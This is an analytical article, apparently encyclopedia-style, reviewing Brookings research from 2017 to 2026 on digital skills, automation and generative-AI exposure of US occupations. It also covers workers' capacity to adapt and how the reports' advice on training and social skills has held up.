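One of the report's models was AT&T, which concluded in 2013 that 100,000 of its 240,000 employees were in jobs that would be outdated within ten years. It spent $250 million on professional development over the next four years and another $30 million a year on tuition. Another model was LaunchCode, a program from St. Louis that had placed over 500 people in apprenticeships and permanent tech jobs. More than 80 percent of its 2016 apprentices ended up in full-time jobs, and their wages doubled on average.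 Both examples are encouraging, but neither has a comparison group, so it's hard to know how many of these workers would have done well anyway.

Muro and colleagues thought teaching everyday software might matter more than training specialists. They suggested that teaching every high school student Salesforce, a program for managing customer records, might do more good than trendier ideas in tech education. Their main evidence was the growing need for digital skills in well-paid jobs that don't require a degree. They also wrote that the more digital of these jobs were growing faster in number and pay, but the main report gives no growth rates for them.

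"Digitalization and the American Workforce" advised schools and employers to cultivate human qualities such as adaptability, curiosity and social intelligence. Citing the World Economic Forum, it said that persuasion, emotional responsiveness and teaching others might soon be in higher demand than "narrow technical skills such as programming". This is in some tension with its call for more programmers. The digital scores can't resolve this because they don't cover social skills. For those, the report relied on other research, such as the economist David Deming's finding that the labor market increasingly rewarded social skills.

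### Microsoft's funding

Muro and colleagues devote a full-page box to the Imagine Academy, a program run by Microsoft, which helped fund the report. The program offered courses and certificates in Microsoft software to all 628 public high schools in North Carolina. By 2017, students there had earned more than 300,000 certificates. Muro and colleagues disclose the funding in the box and list communication with Microsoft staff among its sources.

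Muro and colleagues write that the certificates give students a strong advantage when they first look for work. They cite student testimonials, not data on jobs or pay.

Brookings says in the acknowledgments that the conclusions and recommendations are solely the authors' own, and that its donor-supported work reflects its commitment to independence. Nothing in the report shows that Microsoft influenced the advice, and Burning Glass's count of job postings supports teaching office software. Still, Microsoft stood to gain from this teaching, and the praise for Imagine Academy is weak evidence that the program works.

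### Were digital jobs safer from automation?

The claim that high-digital occupations were safer relies on McKinsey Global Institute estimates of each occupation's automation potential, the share of its tasks that technology already demonstrated by 2017 could do. This share was nearly 60 percent in low-digital occupations and around 30 percent in high-digital ones. It ranged from over 85 percent in production jobs to under 30 percent in computer jobs.

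Across 21 broad occupation groups, differences in digital content accounted for about a third of the variation in automation potential (R² = 0.34). Muro and colleagues call this "mildly reassuring" and conclude that workers with strong digital skills may be "marginally less exposed". In their executive summary, they link digitalization to a reduced risk of automation without these qualifiers.

A correlation across occupations also doesn't show that learning digital skills protects a worker. If a cook takes an Excel course, a machine can still do just as many of the cook's tasks as before.

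Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019), in *Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, used McKinsey's estimates to look ahead to 2030. They found that about 25 percent of US jobs, or 36 million, had high exposure, meaning machines could do more than 70 percent of the tasks. Another 36 percent had medium exposure, and 39 percent had low exposure.

The results mostly matched the 2017 findings. Jobs requiring a bachelor's degree had an average automation potential of 24 percent, compared with 55 percent for other jobs. The average was 47 percent for jobs held by Hispanic workers, who had a lower digital score than Asian workers, and 39 percent for jobs held by Asian workers. Among large metropolitan areas, Toledo averaged 50 percent and San Jose 40 percent.

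Office work was the exception. Secretaries and office clerks had above-average digital scores, yet Muro and colleagues placed office administration among the most vulnerable fields, along with production and food preparation. Much of this work is routine, and the digital score doesn't measure how routine a job is.

### Comparing patents with jobs

McKinsey's estimates combined robots, ordinary software and AI. *What jobs are affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019) examined AI alone, using a method by Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford.

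Webb used a program to extract pairs of verbs and objects, such as "diagnose disease", from the titles of 16,400 AI patents. The program extracted similar pairs from O*NET's descriptions of what workers do. Doctors, for instance, "interpret tests to diagnose patients' condition". The more a job's tasks overlapped with the patents, the higher its AI exposure score. Webb put the scores on a scale where 0 is the average occupation and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

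Of 769 occupations, 740 had at least one match. Muro and colleagues classed about 18 percent of jobs, or 25 million, as highly exposed. Exposure was highest for workers with a bachelor's degree, at 0.21, compared with 0.04 or less for those without one. It rose with pay up to about the 90th percentile, then fell. Market research analysts scored 3.03 and restaurant cooks −1.37.

The authors stress that exposure can help workers or hurt them. It also doesn't mean that any employer has adopted the technology.

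Some of the scores are hard to believe. Computer programmers scored 1.96 but web developers −0.07, although the two jobs have a lot in common. Office and administrative work scored below average, at −0.34. This may be because the patents described the AI of the 2010s, which was better at finding patterns in data than at writing letters. Their most common verbs included "recognize", "predict", "detect" and "classify".

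Some metropolitan areas also rank differently on AI exposure than on the digital score. San Jose ranked first on both, but Bakersfield, which tied for last on the digital score, ranked second on AI exposure. Bakersfield has a lot of agriculture, which had the lowest digital score of any industry and the highest exposure to AI patents.

Jed Kolko, an analyst at the job site Indeed, worried that these results would "muddy the water", because earlier studies had found that less-educated workers were most at risk. Brookings' *AI will affect better-paid workers* replied that the findings would widen the discussion without drawing attention away from lower-paid workers.

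### Generative AI

Two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, Brookings published *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* (Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues, 2024). The report used OpenAI's ratings of the tasks in 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, had rated the tasks on whether a model like GPT-4 could at least halve the time they take.

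More than 30 percent of workers were in occupations where AI could save substantial time on at least half the tasks, and about 85 percent were in occupations where it could do so on at least a tenth. Exposure was high in computer work, business, finance, engineering, and office and administrative support. Elementary school teachers and registered nurses could save substantial time on about a third of their tasks.

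Kinder and colleagues also estimated which tasks AI could complete without human oversight. Office and administrative support stood out again, with high exposure, high automation potential and nearly 19 million workers, most of them women. Overall, 36 percent of women and 25 percent of men were in occupations where AI could halve the time needed to complete tasks.

These estimates could be too high or too low. Kinder and colleagues note that the estimates ignore legal risks, privacy concerns and customers' preferences, all of which can keep employers from using AI. The estimates can also miss a threat to a whole job because they rate each task separately. For example, a retailer can replace a fashion model with an AI-generated one, even though AI can't put on makeup or wear a costume. The ratings describe GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so they probably understate what AI could do by late 2026.

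In 2025, Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* applied the same ratings to local job data. AI could affect at least half the tasks of 43 percent of workers in San Jose, compared with 31 percent in Las Vegas. Toledo, the most automatable large city in the January 2019 report, was now among the less exposed. Exposure averaged 35 percent in metropolitan areas and 30 percent elsewhere, a modest difference.

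Brookings calls this geographic pattern "exactly opposite" to that of earlier automation. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI and American Dynamism* likewise concludes that generative AI overturned the assumptions of the January 2019 report.

### Skills and tasks

The table compares the 2017 digital scores with the later measures.

| | Digital score, 2017 | Automation potential, January 2019 | Overlap with AI patents, November 2019 | Generative AI, 2024–2025 |
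|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a high number means | The job needs more computer skill | Machines could do more of the tasks | The tasks resemble what AI patents describe | AI could save time on more of the tasks |
| Education and pay | Higher in better-paid jobs | Higher in jobs without a degree | Highest with a bachelor's degree | Higher in better-paid jobs and in clerical work |
| Women and men | 48 and 45 | Men higher | −0.06 and 0.22 | 36% and 25% |
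| Highest and lowest of four racial groups | Asian 51, Hispanic 40 | Hispanic 47%, Asian 39% | Asian 0.19, Black 0.02 | No breakdown |
| Examples of cities | San Jose 47, Las Vegas 36 | San Jose 40%, Toledo 50% | San Jose 0.20, Las Vegas −0.16 | San Jose 43%, Las Vegas 31% |

All four columns draw on O*NET, and all the local figures are averages of national values for each occupation. The 2017 report and the later studies therefore can't show how the same job differs from place to place.

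But the studies use different parts of O*NET. The digital score uses ratings of the computer knowledge and activity a job requires, while the AI measures use descriptions of the job's tasks. In the January 2019 report, Muro and colleagues explain that tasks are what people do at work and skills are the capabilities they use to do it.

A bookkeeper, for example, needs to know how to use accounting software, which raises the job's digital score. The AI measures estimate whether a machine could keep the books itself. A job can score high on both, and with generative AI this is often the case, because AI can more easily take on work done mostly on a computer. In 2017, jobs with high digital scores tended to have low automation potential, but by 2024 many of the same jobs were among the most exposed to AI.

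The 2017 finding is compatible with the later ones. San Jose's jobs needed more computer skill than those in Las Vegas, and the robots and software of the time could do less of the work. The technology has since changed, so a high digital score no longer means the same thing for a worker's future.

The results for women and men vary the most between studies. Men's jobs were more exposed in both 2019 studies, but women's were more exposed in 2024. Much of the difference comes from clerical work, which scored low in the patent study and high on OpenAI's ratings.

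### Who could find another job?

Exposure also doesn't show who would suffer most from losing a job. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combined OpenAI's exposure ratings with an index of how easily workers could move to new work. The index is based on workers' savings, their age, the density of the local job market, and how well their skills transfer to other occupations, especially growing ones.

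Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million, including software developers, lawyers and financial managers, were in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million were in occupations with high exposure and low capacity to adapt, and about 86 percent of these workers were women.

The largest occupations in this vulnerable group all had above-average digital scores in the 2017 report.

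| Occupation | Workers | Digital score, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 2.5 million | 55 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 1.7 million | 59 in the report's main text, 62 in its appendix |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 965,000 | 60 |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 831,000 | 63 |

Office jobs like these helped give women a higher average digital score than men in 2017. They are also the main reason most of the vulnerable workers in the 2026 study are women.

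The 6.1 million estimate is sensitive to the method. The working paper behind the study, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), gives the same figure, but their book chapter with the same title gives 3.3 million. The index works best when job losses are isolated. If AI affected many related occupations at once, a secretary's transferable skills would be worth less, because the jobs they transfer to would be shrinking too.

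The geographical pattern also differs. Tech hubs such as San Jose and Seattle have many workers who are highly exposed but well placed to adapt. The vulnerable workers hold a larger share of jobs in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois. Another 2026 study, Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure*, examines where exposed workers live and how they vote.

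### How has the advice held up?

Brookings soon recommended more than training. The January 2019 report still recommended developing "uniquely human qualities", but added subsidized jobs, more income support and a benefit for all displaced workers. Kinder and colleagues emphasized employers' practices, workers' bargaining power and public policy. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above*, from June 2026, sets out a framework of "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts" to support workers and strengthen their economic security.

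The advice to train more IT specialists now looks riskier for people starting out. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Boot camps and apprenticeships usually lead to junior jobs, so they would be harder to justify if those jobs stayed scarce. In France, the Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022.

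However, neither study shows a collapse in jobs. The title of the first begins "No Widespread Displacement", and the Banque de France found no discernible fall in total headcount. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* found that the mix of occupations had changed only marginally faster in the early ChatGPT years than when computers and the internet arrived, and that the change had started before ChatGPT. Experienced developers also rank among the workers best able to adapt.

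AI may affect pay before it affects employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) identified the occupations where AI is used most from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. They report a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in these occupations after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest among the lowest earners, while top earners saw no significant change. This is one early estimate from an investment firm, Apollo Global Management, but it is a reason not to assume that the wage premium for digital jobs will last.

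Teaching everyday software is harder to judge. A student might learn Excel to become an office clerk, which the later studies suggest is a vulnerable career. But Muro and colleagues also had nurses, mechanics and construction supervisors in mind, and these workers may still need basic software skills even if those skills no longer set them apart. None of these studies tests whether people who took such courses did better than similar people who didn't.

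The advice to develop adaptability still seems good, though adaptability may depend less on education than the 2017 report implied. Muro and colleagues treated it as a quality that schools and employers could teach. Only one of the four parts of Manning and colleagues' index concerns skills. The others include a worker's age and the size of their city, which training can't change.

Persuasion has fared worst as an example of something computers can't do. In 2024, Kinder and colleagues listed it among the abilities that generative AI could mimic, along with programming and projecting empathy. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

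Muro and colleagues' prediction, though, was about demand for social skills, while the experiment measured what AI can do. Employers may still want people to sell, teach and negotiate, because customers prefer dealing with a person or because someone has to take responsibility. But the 2017 report gave a different reason, that computers lacked such skills.
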